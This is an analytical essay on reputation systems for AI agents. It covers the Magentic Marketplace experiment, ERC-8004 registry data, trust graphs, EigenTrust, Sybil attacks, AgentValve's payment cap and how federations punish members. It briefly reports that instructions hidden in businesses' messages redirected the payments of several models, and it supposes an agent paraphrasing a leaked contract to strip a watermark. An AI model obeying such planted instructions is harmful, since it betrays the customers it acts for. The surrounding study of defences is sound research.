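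Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested forged reputations more directly in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built at Microsoft. Agents acting for customers searched for businesses, talked to the businesses' agents and chose a business to pay. Some businesses invented awards or large numbers of satisfied customers, and others planted hidden instructions in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of this. The false claims drew extra payments from two small models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b. The hidden instructions redirected all payments by those two models and GPT-4o to the businesses that planted them. Every model also favoured the first offer it received, so a fast reply gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of better quality. These models are old, and newer ones may be harder to fool, but as with checking credentials, it is safer to let ordinary program code count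 the verified reports.

### ERC-8004, a public registry of reports

The largest public attempt to give agents a shared record is ERC-8004, a standard for programs that run on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), dated August 2025, proposed three registries: one to give each agent an identifier, one to store reports from customers, and one to store the results of independent checks such as re-execution. Security was meant to be proportional to the stakes of a task, which could range from ordering pizza to medical diagnosis. The reports registry would publish reports in a common form, and other services would use them to score how trustworthy each agent was.

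A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, required a score from 0 to 100 and the rated agent's signed permission for each reviewer. Requiring permission blocks reviews from strangers, but an agent can also give permission to its own Sybil identities, and according to the draft, attackers could still inflate the reputation of fake agents. The deployed version needs no permission, and anyone can report on an agent except its registered owner or manager. A customer whom B has cheated can now complain without B's consent, but a rival who has never used B can also complain.

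The designers considered requiring proof of payment but left it optional. According to a reply in the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, they did not want to tie the registry to one payment protocol, and some services are free or take payment elsewhere. They also left scoring to others because they thought nobody would base a decision on a single report.

The registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined everything recorded up to 13 May on Ethereum and two cheaper chains, BNB Smart Chain and Base:

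| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no report left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of a report | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

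Most entries are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 per cent of agents never published a registration file. The abstract describes the services as "live", but the percentages count declared services, so the share that would answer a request may be lower. People also reported on agents without a service. On Base, 11,800 of the 28,592 agents with reports had no file address when the study ended.

The reports are also hard to combine. The standard lets a reviewer enter almost any number and attach any label. Some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5, others used 0 to 100, and others entered response times or revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, reports labelled "review" mixed the two rating scales, so a 4 might be a very high score or a very low one.

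Combined with a plain average, this freedom lets a single report set any score. If an agent has *n* reports with a mean of *m*, one more report moves the mean to a target *t* when its value is

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most frequently rated agent had 1,552 reports with a mean of 99.9, and one report of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero. The registry's summary function averages only reports from reviewers the caller lists, so the false report would affect only callers who list the attacker or average the raw data themselves.

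Very few reports include evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Among those with a readable supporting file, 95 to 100 per cent had neither a payment reference nor a task reference. Some honest reviewers may have left these out, so Xiong and colleagues also looked at payments on Base. Only 6.2 per cent of reviewers there had ever sent a payment of the type used by x402, a protocol for paying per web request, and they wrote 5.1 per cent of the reports. The share of reports backed by such a payment could be even smaller, because a reviewer may have paid one agent and rated another. But this method misses free services and payments made by other means.

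### How the study flagged reviewers

An account on these chains needs a little currency to pay transaction fees, and its first funds usually come from another account. Xiong and colleagues traced the first payment each reviewer received back to the account that sent it, then did the same for that account, and so on. They flagged any two reviewers who led back to the same account, even if the reviewers were on different chains, such as Ethereum and Base.

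Honest reviewers can share a source of money. Two strangers may buy currency from the same exchange, which often pays withdrawals from an ordinary account, or a marketplace may give its new customers a small starting sum. The team excluded smart contracts (programs that can hold money on the chain) as first funders, but this doesn't exclude an exchange's ordinary accounts, and the team gave no error rate. The sample on BNB Smart Chain was also small, with the 59.2 per cent figure representing 45 of 76 reviewers.

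The method can also miss forgers. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts through a smart contract, so the rule did not cover them. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction.

The reviewers' behaviour is better evidence of coordination than their funding alone. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reports on 312 agents, almost three quarters of all reports on that chain. 73 per cent of their reports gave a score of exactly 70, a pattern that 20 independent customers would be unlikely to produce.

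Coordinated reports may still be honest, though. In Liu (2026), *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, one address wrote 645 of the 980 reports on the first 10,000 agents. Common labels included "liveness" and "reachability", which an honest service might use when checking whether agents respond. Liu says that the dataset's warning flags are not a finding of malice. Flagged reports can also lower scores. On BNB Smart Chain, where some reports remained after the flagged ones were removed, the typical agent's score went up.

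On Ethereum, the flagged reports look more like promotion. They affected 81 per cent of the rated agents that declared a service, and removing them lowered the median score by 15.9 points among agents that still had other reports. On Base, the flagged reports covered working agents and empty entries about equally, which suggests automated mass reporting.

The payment references make the flags harder to interpret. On Base, 92.6 per cent of reports that claimed proof of payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reports without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the claim is worthless because nobody verifies it. Yet 669 of these reports cite a code that leads to a real payment, in all but one case to the shared account of a single job platform. Forgers may have copied the codes, or paid themselves through the platform. The platform or an exchange may also have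 funded real customers' accounts, in which case the method flagged honest people. Distinguishing these explanations would require matching each payment to the reviewer and the agent, which the shared account prevents.

The exact percentages of flagged reviewers are therefore uncertain. The paper's results also vary a little, since another of its tables gives the share of agents left without reports as 15.5, 72.3 and 89.4 per cent. But even if half of the flags were wrong, A could not tell from the registry which reports to believe.

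### What 25 forged reports cost

At the median prices, the 25 clean reports that B needs would cost firm Y about $1.38 on Ethereum, 11 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 7 cents on Base. Giving each report its own account requires 25 more small payments, which might double the total, but that is still far less than the €10,000 that selling one contract brings in.

At prices this low, the reports lose most of their value as evidence. As with the translators' association's test, a clean record justifies the deal only if no more than about a third of dishonest agents have one. At 7 cents, A should expect more than a third of them to buy one.

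Attacking a competitor is even cheaper. A rival pays about a quarter of a cent to post one bad report on Base, and under the beta rule B needs 25 more satisfied customers to make up for it.

Little money has been at risk so far. Among agents on Base with payments that Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median agent had received $0.70, and the mean was $16.74. That is still about 259 times the median cost of a forged report. Both figures omit payments that went through shared accounts.

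Later data show that there are few real records to protect. In the forum post *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, which covers Ethereum up to 9 June, OB-David counted about 34,000 agents. About 95 per cent had no reviewer, and only 35 had more than four. At most 35 agents on Ethereum could therefore have had reports from 25 different reviewers, even if every report was genuine. OB-David also found that agents rarely rated other agents. This last finding is less certain, because an agent can write reports from an ordinary account, and many dealings leave no trace on the chain.

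### Proposed repairs

Xiong and colleagues sent their main findings to the Ethereum team behind the standard and revised the paper after the team commented. The standard's drafts had left fake reviewers to services that would rate the reviewers, and Xiong and colleagues found that these services did not yet exist. According to the software vendor RNWY, Davide Crapis, who co-wrote the standard, proposed independent monitoring services in February.

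Xiong and colleagues recommend some simple repairs. Each label should have a fixed scale, and the registry should cap the influence of any one reviewer, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Replacing the mean with the median would stop a single absurd number from determining a score, but an attacker could still outvote honest reviewers. Even for the agent with 1,552 reports, a majority would cost about $4 at Base's prices, and the average rated agent on Base has only about four reports.

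Requiring more reports does not prevent forgery either, because forged reports are so cheap. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal to combine an agent's records from several chains, halves the score of an agent with one report and gives full weight only to scores based on at least 1,024 reports. Forging that many on Base would cost $2.76. The proposal also carries penalties across chains, so an agent cannot escape them by switching chains, but its operator could still register a new agent with no link to the old one.

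Payment-backed reports would raise the price of forgery more. The registry would accept a report only if the reviewer had paid the rated agent before writing it. But Firm Y can pay itself and lose only the fees. If Y sends B 25 payments of €1,000 and the fees are 2 per cent, the record costs €500. Fees would have to reach 40 per cent to cancel out the €10,000 from one leak, and honest customers would pay them too. The rule would also exclude reports from users of free services.

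Xiong and colleagues therefore suggest that the cost of changing a score should rise with the value the score protects, for instance through a deposit that a reviewer loses after a successful dispute. Someone would have to settle these disputes. A contributor to the *ERC-8004* thread argued against building such deposits into the standard because one design would not suit every use and agents should be free to choose their own.

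Another trick is to build a reputation on easy jobs and use it to get hard ones. Records tied to context address this. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate record for each type of work, in which reports count for more if someone checked the work thoroughly. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92 per cent success rate, and ten security audits that an automated scanner checked. A newer agent has completed 30 security audits with an 85 per cent success rate, all reviewed by experts. For an important audit, the framework ignores the debugging record and favours the newer agent.

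Even with separate records, the newer agent comes out ahead on security only if a scanner's approval counts for less than an expert's. If the two count equally and the first agent passed all ten scanner checks, the beta rule gives it 11/12, or 0.92, compared with about 0.83 for the newer agent. If a scanner's approval counts as a fifth of an expert's, the ten checks equal two good reports, and the first agent's score drops to 0.75. Chishti and colleagues leave open how to set these weights, and they have neither built nor tested the framework. They also warn that agents and the people who check their work could collude.

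A could instead count only the reports of reviewers it has some reason to believe. ERC-8004 supports this by letting a caller list the reviewers whose reports it wants. The proposal *Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* objects that reviewers must then be publicly identifiable, which would reveal who deals with whom, and suggests using anonymous credentials. Even if Firm X knows 20 reviewers well enough to believe them, probably none of them has ever used B, so A would have to rely on reviewers whom those 20 trust.

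## Trust graphs and their limits

To find reviewers whom its 20 known reviewers trust, A needs a trust graph, a network that records who trusts whom. Its nodes are agents, and a link from A to C means A trusts C, usually with a number for how much. The link runs one way, so C need not trust A. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) distinguishes a link of zero, which can result from a mix of good and bad dealings, from a missing link, which means two agents have never dealt with each other.

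### What A can infer through C

Suppose A trusts C, and C trusts B. C has translated for firm X for years without a leak. When C is busy, it passes restaurant menus on to B, which has always returned them on time. Both links are accurate, but C has never given B anything confidential and would not have noticed a leak. If A sends B a confidential contract because of these links, A relies on knowledge about B that C doesn't have.

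A's trust in C's conduct is therefore different from trust in C's recommendations. To learn about B from C, A has to believe that C judges other agents well on this kind of work and reports honestly. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) argues that computers that share genuine files are also likely to report honestly on others. But in one attack the paper considers, a group of malicious computers shares only genuine files and uses the trust it earns to recommend another group that shares only fakes.

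Even a good recommendation counts for less with each agent it passes through. Suppose C puts the probability that B is honest at 0.98, and A thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that C's judgement is sound. If it isn't, A knows nothing about B and assumes a probability of 0.5. A's estimate is then 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.93, which is below the 0.96 it needs for the contract. If C knows B only through D, and A has the same 90 per cent confidence in D's judgement, the estimate drops to 0.81 × 0.98 + 0.19 × 0.5, or about 0.89.

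A second path from A to B in a trust graph adds little evidence if both recommendations come from the same source. Microsoft's proposed rule against passing trust on without consent avoids mistakes such as counting that source twice, but A also loses whatever an intermediary, C, knows about B.

### The PGP web of trust

The best-known trust graph among strangers grew up around PGP, a program for encrypting and signing email. PGP users needed to know whether a public key belonged to the person named on it. Phil Zimmermann, who wrote PGP, wanted them to find out from each other instead of from a central authority, and he described this idea in the 1992 manual for version 2.0.

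Two users would meet, often at a "key-signing party", check each other's identity papers and compare hashes of their keys. Each would then sign the other's key and usually upload the signature to a public key server.

A user who later found an unknown key could look for signatures by people he already trusted. He told his software how much he trusted each of them to check keys carefully. Under a common rule, the software accepted a key if one fully trusted person or three partially trusted people had signed it, and the user could change these numbers. PGP thus kept the two kinds of trust apart, since signatures recorded who had connected a key to a name and the user's private settings recorded how much he trusted each signer's checks.

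On a longer path, the user had to trust every person to sign carefully. Two strangers often have a short path between them, but the user rarely knows the people in the middle. The rule of three also assumes that signers make independent mistakes. If each has a 10 per cent chance of accepting a forged passport, all three will accept it only once in 1,000 cases. But signers who all examined the same passport at the same party may well have made the same mistake.

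Researchers measured the graph by its "strong set", the largest group of keys in which every key has a path to every other. Henk Penning charted its growth from about 18,000 keys in early 2003 to about 62,000 at the start of 2018. By May 2019 it had shrunk to about 57,500. Analysts also calculated the average number of steps to a key from the others in the set. A key with a low average is well connected, but the people who signed it may still have been careless.

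The main obstacle to growth was the work involved. Newcomers had to find people who would meet them, which was hard in remote areas, and a signature from another newcomer hardly helped. A software user might need to verify hundreds of components by thousands of developers around the world. Fetching a developer's key from his website and letting the browser check the site's certificate was much easier, but it meant relying on a central authority. Early PGP keys also had no expiry date, so people kept using keys that their owners had lost.

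The open key servers also let anyone attach a signature to anyone's key. In June 2019, attackers attached so many junk signatures to the keys of two well-known developers that common software could no longer handle the keys. The makers of GnuPG, a widely used free program compatible with PGP, responded by making it ignore other people's signatures from key servers by default. This cut users off from the graph's main source of links.

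Even a perfect web of trust of this kind would only tell A whose key B holds, not how firm Y treats documents.

### EigenTrust

EigenTrust scores agents by their conduct. Kamvar and colleagues designed it for file-sharing networks, where some computers answered almost any request with a fake file. Each agent counts its satisfactory dealings with every other agent, subtracts the unsatisfactory ones, and replaces negative results with zero. It then divides each result by the total, so that its ratings add up to 1. If A's only positive results are 6 for D and 2 for F, A gives D 0.75 and F 0.25. Dividing by the total prevents an attacker from handing out unlimited trust, but replacing negative results with zero makes a mostly bad record count the same as no record.

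The scores are the solution of

**t** = (1 − *a*)*C*ᵀ**t** + *a***p**

- **t** is the list of all agents' scores, which add up to 1.
- *C* is the table of ratings (not the agent C). The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of its trust that agent *i* gives to agent *j*.
- *C*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. Multiplying it by **t** adds up the ratings each agent receives, weighted by the scores of the agents that gave them.
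- **p** is a list that divides a total of 1 among a few pre-trusted agents and gives everyone else zero.
- *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the scores comes from **p** instead of from ratings.

Since **t** appears on both sides, the agents start with a guess and apply the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. In a simulated network of 1,000 computers, this took fewer than ten rounds.

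Consider four agents. A and D are honest and rate only each other. Firm Y runs B and E, which also rate only each other. Without pre-trusted agents, *a* is 0 and everyone starts with 0.25. With them, *a* is 0.2, and A and D each have 0.5 in **p**. The last two columns show what happens if D is pleased with a menu that B translated and splits its trust equally between A and B:

| Agent | No honest rating of B, no pre-trusted agents | No honest rating of B, A and D pre-trusted | D also rates B, no pre-trusted agents | D also rates B, A and D pre-trusted |
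|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| E | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Without pre-trusted agents, B and E hold half of all trust before either has done a job for anyone else. Once D rates B, some trust flows to B in every round and none comes back, so the two colluders end up with all of it. Pre-trusted agents prevent this as long as no honest agent rates B or E. But after one such rating, B has the highest score even with pre-trusted agents.

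E is a Sybil identity created by firm Y, and it raised B's score by 60 per cent. If E had not existed and B had rated nobody, B would have scored 0.18. Setting *a* to 0.5 would reduce the colluders' combined share from 0.53 to 0.21, but the scores would then depend more on which agents are pre-trusted and less on how agents have behaved.

Larger simulations point the same way. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets* (Traupman, 2007), attackers who exchanged praise with 50 Sybil identities more than doubled their scores, and even one Sybil identity produced a measurable gain. Kamvar and colleagues had reported better results for malicious computers acting individually, with fakes making up only about 10 per cent of downloads even when as many as 70 per cent of computers were malicious. Traupman accepts that the scores contain useful information but calls the Kamvar group's evaluation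 of collusion flawed.

A also can't use an EigenTrust score as its estimate *p*. The scores add up to 1, so in a network of 1,000 agents the average is 0.001 however honest everyone is. Traupman found that scores rise roughly in line with the number of dealings, which favours experienced agents over trustworthy ones. If everyone picks the agent with the highest score, that agent gets more work and an even higher score. In one of Kamvar and colleagues' simulations, a single computer was heading towards serving nearly every request it could answer, and a different computer dominated in each run. They therefore recommend choosing at random in proportion to the scores and giving agents with a score of zero, including newcomers, a 10 per cent chance.

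### Copying the whole graph

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, studied symmetric reputation functions, in which an agent's score depends only on the pattern of links. If two agents swapped places in the graph, they would also swap scores. They proved that an attacker can game every such function with Sybil identities, except for trivial ones that give everybody the same score.

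In Tang's sketch of the proof, the attacker copies everyone else. Suppose honest agent H has the highest score and B wants to beat it. Firm Y creates a Sybil copy of every agent except B and reproduces every link among them, including their links to and from B. The graph now consists of two identical halves joined at B. A symmetric function must give both halves the same scores, so the copy of H scores the same as H. Firm Y therefore controls an identity that matches the best honest score.

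The attack can work even if no honest agent makes a mistake. At the median fee that Xiong and colleagues found for ERC-8004, copying all the reports on the Base chain would cost about $330, plus the cost of registering the copies. The attacker may not need a full copy. According to Loiseau's (2016) lecture notes in *Network Economics*, every symmetric function remains vulnerable even when the attacker can add only one identity.

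The proof above doesn't apply directly to EigenTrust once *a* is greater than 0, because firm Y can't copy an agent's place on the pre-trusted list. Traupman counts EigenTrust as symmetric because everyone who asks gets the same scores. EigenTrust can still be manipulated, as the table and Traupman's simulations show, because trust that reaches B can circulate between B and its Sybil identities before it returns to the list.

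Cheng and Friedman also found functions that resist Sybil identities, which score everyone from one agent's viewpoint. If A measures trust along paths that start at A, firm Y gains nothing by copying the graph, because no honest agent has a link to the copies and every path to them passes through B. PGP users did something similar when they chose whose signatures to believe.

One such function is maximum flow, which treats each link as a pipe with limited capacity and measures how much trust A could send to B through all the pipes together. B can't increase this amount by adding identities behind itself. But if A's trust reaches a rival through B, B may still overtake the rival by cutting its own link on that path. Ranking agents by their shortest path from A prevents both manipulations, because any agent that A reaches only through B is already further away than B. However, A then ignores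 all evidence except the shortest path. Tang found more generally that reputation systems that are harder to manipulate tend to use less of the information in the graph.

Even a score that B can't raise may fail to protect A. Suppose A's only link towards B has a capacity of 10. B gets a score of 10, but so does each Sybil identity behind B if the links between them are large enough. Firm Y could use each identity to cheat A once and then discard it. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) therefore proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another.

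### AgentValve's cap on payments

A can close this gap by making all identities behind the link share the capacity as a single budget. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) proposed a protocol that limits the damage each malicious user can do, but a party with many identities can do that much damage through each one. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) caps the total damage instead. It adapts the method of Bazaar, a 2011 design for online marketplaces with a central operator, to a program on a blockchain.

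Suppose firm Y runs B and any number of Sybil identities, with links of 1,000 among them. A and C are honest, and each has one link of 10 into this group. Any payment from an honest agent into the group has to cross one of those two links, so honest agents can have at most 20 at risk at any time, whether Y runs four identities or 10,000.

A payment works as follows:

1. A finds one or more paths to B with enough free capacity for the payment. To pay 15, A could use its own link for 10 and send 5 through C, provided its link to C has room.
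2. The program checks the paths, transfers the money to B and reserves the same amount of capacity on every link used. Other payments can't use this capacity in the meantime.
3. If A reports that it is satisfied, the program frees the capacity and adds the amount of the payment to A's direct link to B. A neutral report only frees the capacity. So does a missed deadline.
4. If A reports a bad job, the program permanently deletes the reserved capacity.

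"Capacity" here is only a limit on what A may pay along a path. C doesn't put up any money when A pays B through it. But if B cheats, A's link to C and C's link to B both shrink, so C loses some of A's trust for having led A to B.

AgentValve still relies on the doubtful inference that an agent that does good work also recommends trustworthy agents. A's link to C grows when C does good work for A, and A can then use that link to pay agents that C trusts. Unlike in EigenTrust, if the inference is wrong, A can lose no more than the link's capacity at that moment.

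To test the cap, Zhang and colleagues built a graph from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum. They declared five regions of it hostile and added up to 10,000 Sybil identities to each. The amount at risk stayed at the capacity of the links into each region. Under two simpler policies, one adding up positive reports and the other the value of reported dealings, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of identities. These tests mainly confirm that the program does what the proof requires, because the cap follows from the design and the simpler policies had no defence against Sybil identities.

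A payment over a single direct link is the cheapest type. It costs about $0.04 to $0.21 in blockchain fees, about three times the fee for an ordinary token transfer. It may also be the most common type, since 87 per cent of the payments in the Ethereum data went to someone the payer had paid before. A payment along one path of eight links would cost roughly $0.11 to $0.56 at the same prices. A's report afterwards adds at most a few cents.

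### What the cap leaves out

The cap limits how much honest agents can have at risk at one moment, but they can lose more than that over time. If A doesn't notice that B has cheated it, the capacity is freed at the deadline and B can cheat again. Under a cap of 20, honest agents could lose 200 over ten undetected rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adapting the deadline to the type of service.

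B can also raise its cap by doing good work before it cheats. If A always spends as much as its direct link allows and is always satisfied, the link doubles with every job. A link that starts at 10 reaches 1,280 after seven jobs, by which time B has earned 1,270. B can then take the next payment and deliver nothing.

Another problem for firm X is that AgentValve counts only the payment. Even if A pays B €1,000 for the translation, a leak would cost firm X €50,000. The cap suits purchases in which the buyer's worst outcome is losing the payment.

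### How malicious buyers use up capacity

A dishonest buyer can attack the graph by complaining about good work. Suppose firm Y's agent E pays another of Y's agents along a path through several honest agents, then reports that the job was done badly. The money stays with Y, but the program deletes capacity on every link along the path, including the links between honest agents.

AgentValve limits this by making E pay for access. E gets a link to an honest agent only by buying something from one and reporting that it was satisfied. Each false complaint uses up some of that link's capacity. If paths can have at most *H* links, every unit that attackers pay to honest agents lets them destroy at most *H* − 1 units of capacity between honest agents. With a limit of six links, attackers who spend 10 units could destroy up to 50. Zhang and colleagues also derive a tighter bound, which would be 40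 in this case.

In artificial graphs built for the worst case, the damage equaled the *H* − 1 limit. In the Ethereum graph, narrow links elsewhere on the path usually reduced the damage. When paths could have eight links, attackers there destroyed an average of 3.6 units per unit spent. These ratios may overstate an attacker's cost, because E receives a service for its money and might even get a refund.

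The damage also depends on which links disappear. Removing the most important of the Ethereum graph's 1,628 links disconnected 12 per cent of the pairs that had a path between them. Removing the 50 most important disconnected 51 per cent, compared with only 6 per cent when 50 links were removed at random. An attacker would still have to get onto suitable paths, but a young network with few alternative routes has good targets.

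E can block honest buyers without destroying anything. It makes a payment, files no report, waits for the deadline to free the reserved capacity, and reserves it again. Limiting the length and number of paths reduces how much capacity one payment can block, but Zhang and colleagues leave a fuller defence to later work.

### Are the starting agents a central authority?

Trust in AgentValve starts with agents called TrustRoots. Whoever sets up the program chooses them and gives their links an initial capacity. A new seller obtains its first incoming link from a TrustRoot by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the link's capacity. A new buyer makes its first payment through a TrustRoot to a seller that the TrustRoot has a link to. The security proof assumes that every TrustRoot is honest.

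This looks a lot like a central authority. Kamvar and colleagues, whose EigenTrust has the same feature, called pre-trusted agents essential and suggested that the network's designers could fill the role. Traupman called the power of pre-trusted agents "an invitation for corruption". In his simulations, Sybil identities created by a pre-trusted agent had on average nine times the reputation of those created by others. In AgentValve, a corrupt TrustRoot could create a link to an accomplice by paying it and praising its service, at a cost of little more than the transaction fees. Newcomers' first payments could then go to the accomplice.

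TrustRoots don't judge anyone. The program gives a link to every seller that pays the fee, within a budget fixed in advance, and after the set-up nobody needs an operator's permission to take part. TrustRoots also become less important over time. Once an agent has its own links, it can pay other agents along them without involving a TrustRoot, and no TrustRoot can forbid it to deal with another agent.

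This reply is convincing for established agents but not for newcomers. The protocol gives A no way to declare that it trusts a firm it has known for years. A new seller therefore can't receive a payment until a TrustRoot's budget has room for it, so whoever sets the budget controls how fast the market can grow. Letting agents declare links freely would remove this power, but attackers could then give themselves links to honest agents without paying, and the limit on false complaints would no longer hold. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) argues that there are inherent trade-offs in making a decentralised reputation system general, Sybil-resistant and "trustless". AgentValve gives up some trustlessness to gain Sybil resistance, mainly when new agents join.

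### The price for honest newcomers

The cap applies to honest and dishonest agents alike because the program can't distinguish between them. An honest translator that wanted to accept a €1,000 job on its first day would have to pay a nonrefundable €1,000 fee. It could instead pay €10 and start with jobs worth up to €10, much like the newcomers in Friedman and Resnick's model, who have to accept worse treatment at first.

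Few links are a problem even for agents that have already joined. The Ethereum graph had 1,055 owners, with an average of about 1.5 links in each direction. Only 1.8 per cent of the possible pairs of payer and recipient had any path between them. Zhang and colleagues sampled 100 of these connected pairs and tried to send a payment of at most 0.00494 ether, about $12. They did the same in an artificial network of 8,192 agents with six outgoing links each, using payments of up to 50 units over links of 10 to 100:

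| Limits on a payment's route | Payments accepted, Ethereum graph | Payments accepted, artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| 2 links, 1 path | 13% | 0% |
| 6 links, 4 paths | 41% | 85% |
| 10 links, 8 paths | 50% | 100% |

For 44 per cent of the sampled pairs in the Ethereum graph, the links were too small to carry the payment under any limits. Fewer than 2 per cent of all pairs are connected, so if half of those can trade, only about one pair in 100 could have made even a $12 payment. The true figure could be lower, because the graph counts every past payment as one that satisfied the buyer.

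The artificial network shows that the problem would largely disappear if agents had more links. But agents get links by trading, which already requires links.

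## How a federation can punish a member

AgentValve's cap on payments doesn't cover the harm from a leaked contract. A federation could instead try to make leaking unprofitable. It has no police, so its members can only decide whom they deal with. That is enough to deter a dishonest member if five things are true:

1. Members notice the misconduct.
2. They can tie it to an identity that the offender can't shed.
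3. True news of it reaches other members.
4. Those members refuse to deal with the offender, even if refusing costs them something.
5. The offender loses more than it gained by cheating.

### How much trade an offender has to lose

Suppose trade with the federation earns firm Y 1 a round, in thousands of euros, and a rival offers Y 10 for firm X's contract. Y values income less the later it arrives. With a discount factor of 0.95, income one round away counts for 0.95 of income now, income two rounds away for 0.95², and so on. Y's future trade is therefore worth

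0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 0.95 / (1 − 0.95) = 19

The leak becomes unprofitable only if Y loses more than 10 of those 19, or about 53 per cent of its future trade. This doesn't require every member to stop trading with Y, but small failures at each step can make the punishment too weak. Suppose members notice 85 per cent of leaks and trace 85 per cent of those to Y. Suppose also that the news reaches members who account for 85 per cent of Y's trade, and that 85 per cent of that trade stops. The expected loss is then 0.85⁴ × 19, or about 9.9, so the leak is still profitable. If each figure were 90 per cent, the expected loss would be about 12.5, and the leak would be unprofitable.

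The result also depends on how long Y expects to stay in business. With a discount factor of 0.90, its future trade is worth only 9, so even a complete boycott can't deter a leak worth 10.

Exclusion does not deter Y if Y can easily return under a new name, because Y then loses only the trade from the rounds it sits out. If Y regains all its trade after three rounds, it loses 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86, or about 2.7, and it can then leak again. An honest Y earns 1 in every round, which is worth 20 counting the current round. If Y keeps leaking and sitting out three rounds, it earns 11 in every fourth round, which is worth about 59. To deter the leak, the federation has to keep Y out for at least 15 rounds.

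### Noticing a leak and naming the leaker

If members notice one leak in five and respond with a complete and permanent boycott, Y loses only 0.2 × 19 = 3.8 per leak on average. Members could deter Y more effectively by posing as buyers of stolen documents and offering it money for a dummy contract. Y gains 10 − 3.8 = 6.2 on average from accepting a real offer but loses 19 from accepting an undercover one. If more than a quarter of offers are undercover, Y loses on average by accepting them.

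Members also have to trace a leak to the right firm. If X sends a contract to three translators and words one harmless sentence differently in each copy, X can tell from the leaked text which translator's copy it came from. But B can remove this mark by having a language model paraphrase the contract before selling it.

The best defence against re-entry is to attach the record to the operator instead of the agent. *Trust Without Trusting* (Kroehl, 2026) describes a registry that does this, so if firm Y replaces B with a new agent, Y's past violations carry over. The method works only if Y can't obtain a second operator identifier. MolTrust, the company behind the paper, owns the registry.

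*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes tying every agent to a legal person, under a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). The public records contain no names, but the registrar knows who is behind each agent and refuses to register new agents for a person whose earlier agents lost their authority. Y's owners could still set up a new company, but that takes more effort than creating a key. Both designs make re-entry harder by relying on a registry to decide who counts as the same operator, which brings back some of the central authority that a federation is supposed to do without.

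### Getting the news to other members

A boycott also has to start soon enough. If every member permanently refuses Y after a delay of *k* rounds, Y loses 19 × 0.95ᵏ. This stays above 10 for delays of up to 12 rounds, provided Y doesn't cheat again during the delay.

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that a community can sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to itself. Under this method, called contagion, a member that has been cheated starts cheating everyone it meets, its victims do the same, and cooperation collapses. Fear of this collapse keeps members from cheating in the first place. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky associate contagion with large groups, where members know little about each other's past, and exclusion with small groups that can observe conduct accurately.

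Contagion is a dangerous policy for agents that make mistakes. With random pairing in a federation of 1,000, one cheating member turns about 64 per cent of members into cheats within ten rounds and 98 per cent within twelve. A garbled document mistaken for cheating could do as much damage as actual cheating.

Kandori's other main result requires more information but avoids the collapse. Each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community updates it by a fixed rule. For example, a leak might put B in bad standing for 15 rounds, during which members can refuse to deal with B without harming their own standing. Kandori proved that such labels can sustain any outcome that benefits all members. The proof leaves open who keeps the labels accurate, and reports are easy to forge.

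Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, give this job to a judge who keeps records but has no power to force anyone. In their model, a deal goes like this:

1. Each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the other has failed to pay an earlier judgment.
2. They trade, and either may cheat.
3. A victim may complain for a fee, but only if he consulted the judge beforehand.
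4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages.
5. The offender decides whether to pay, and the judge records any refusal.

Traders don't deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment. For firm Y, damages of more than 10 would make a leak unprofitable, provided the victim always wins its case. Y would pay up to 19 to keep its future trade, so any award between 10 and 19 deters the leak, and Y would pay it voluntarily. The rule about consulting the judge first gives traders a reason to pay for the records instead of relying on others to do so.

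The economists were modeling the medieval Champagne fairs. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) argues that public authorities enforced contracts there. The model still explains how records could replace force, but the fairs are weak evidence that they did. A judge could also demand bribes to keep a trader's record clean, a problem that Milgrom and colleagues examine.

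### Why members would refuse a profitable partner

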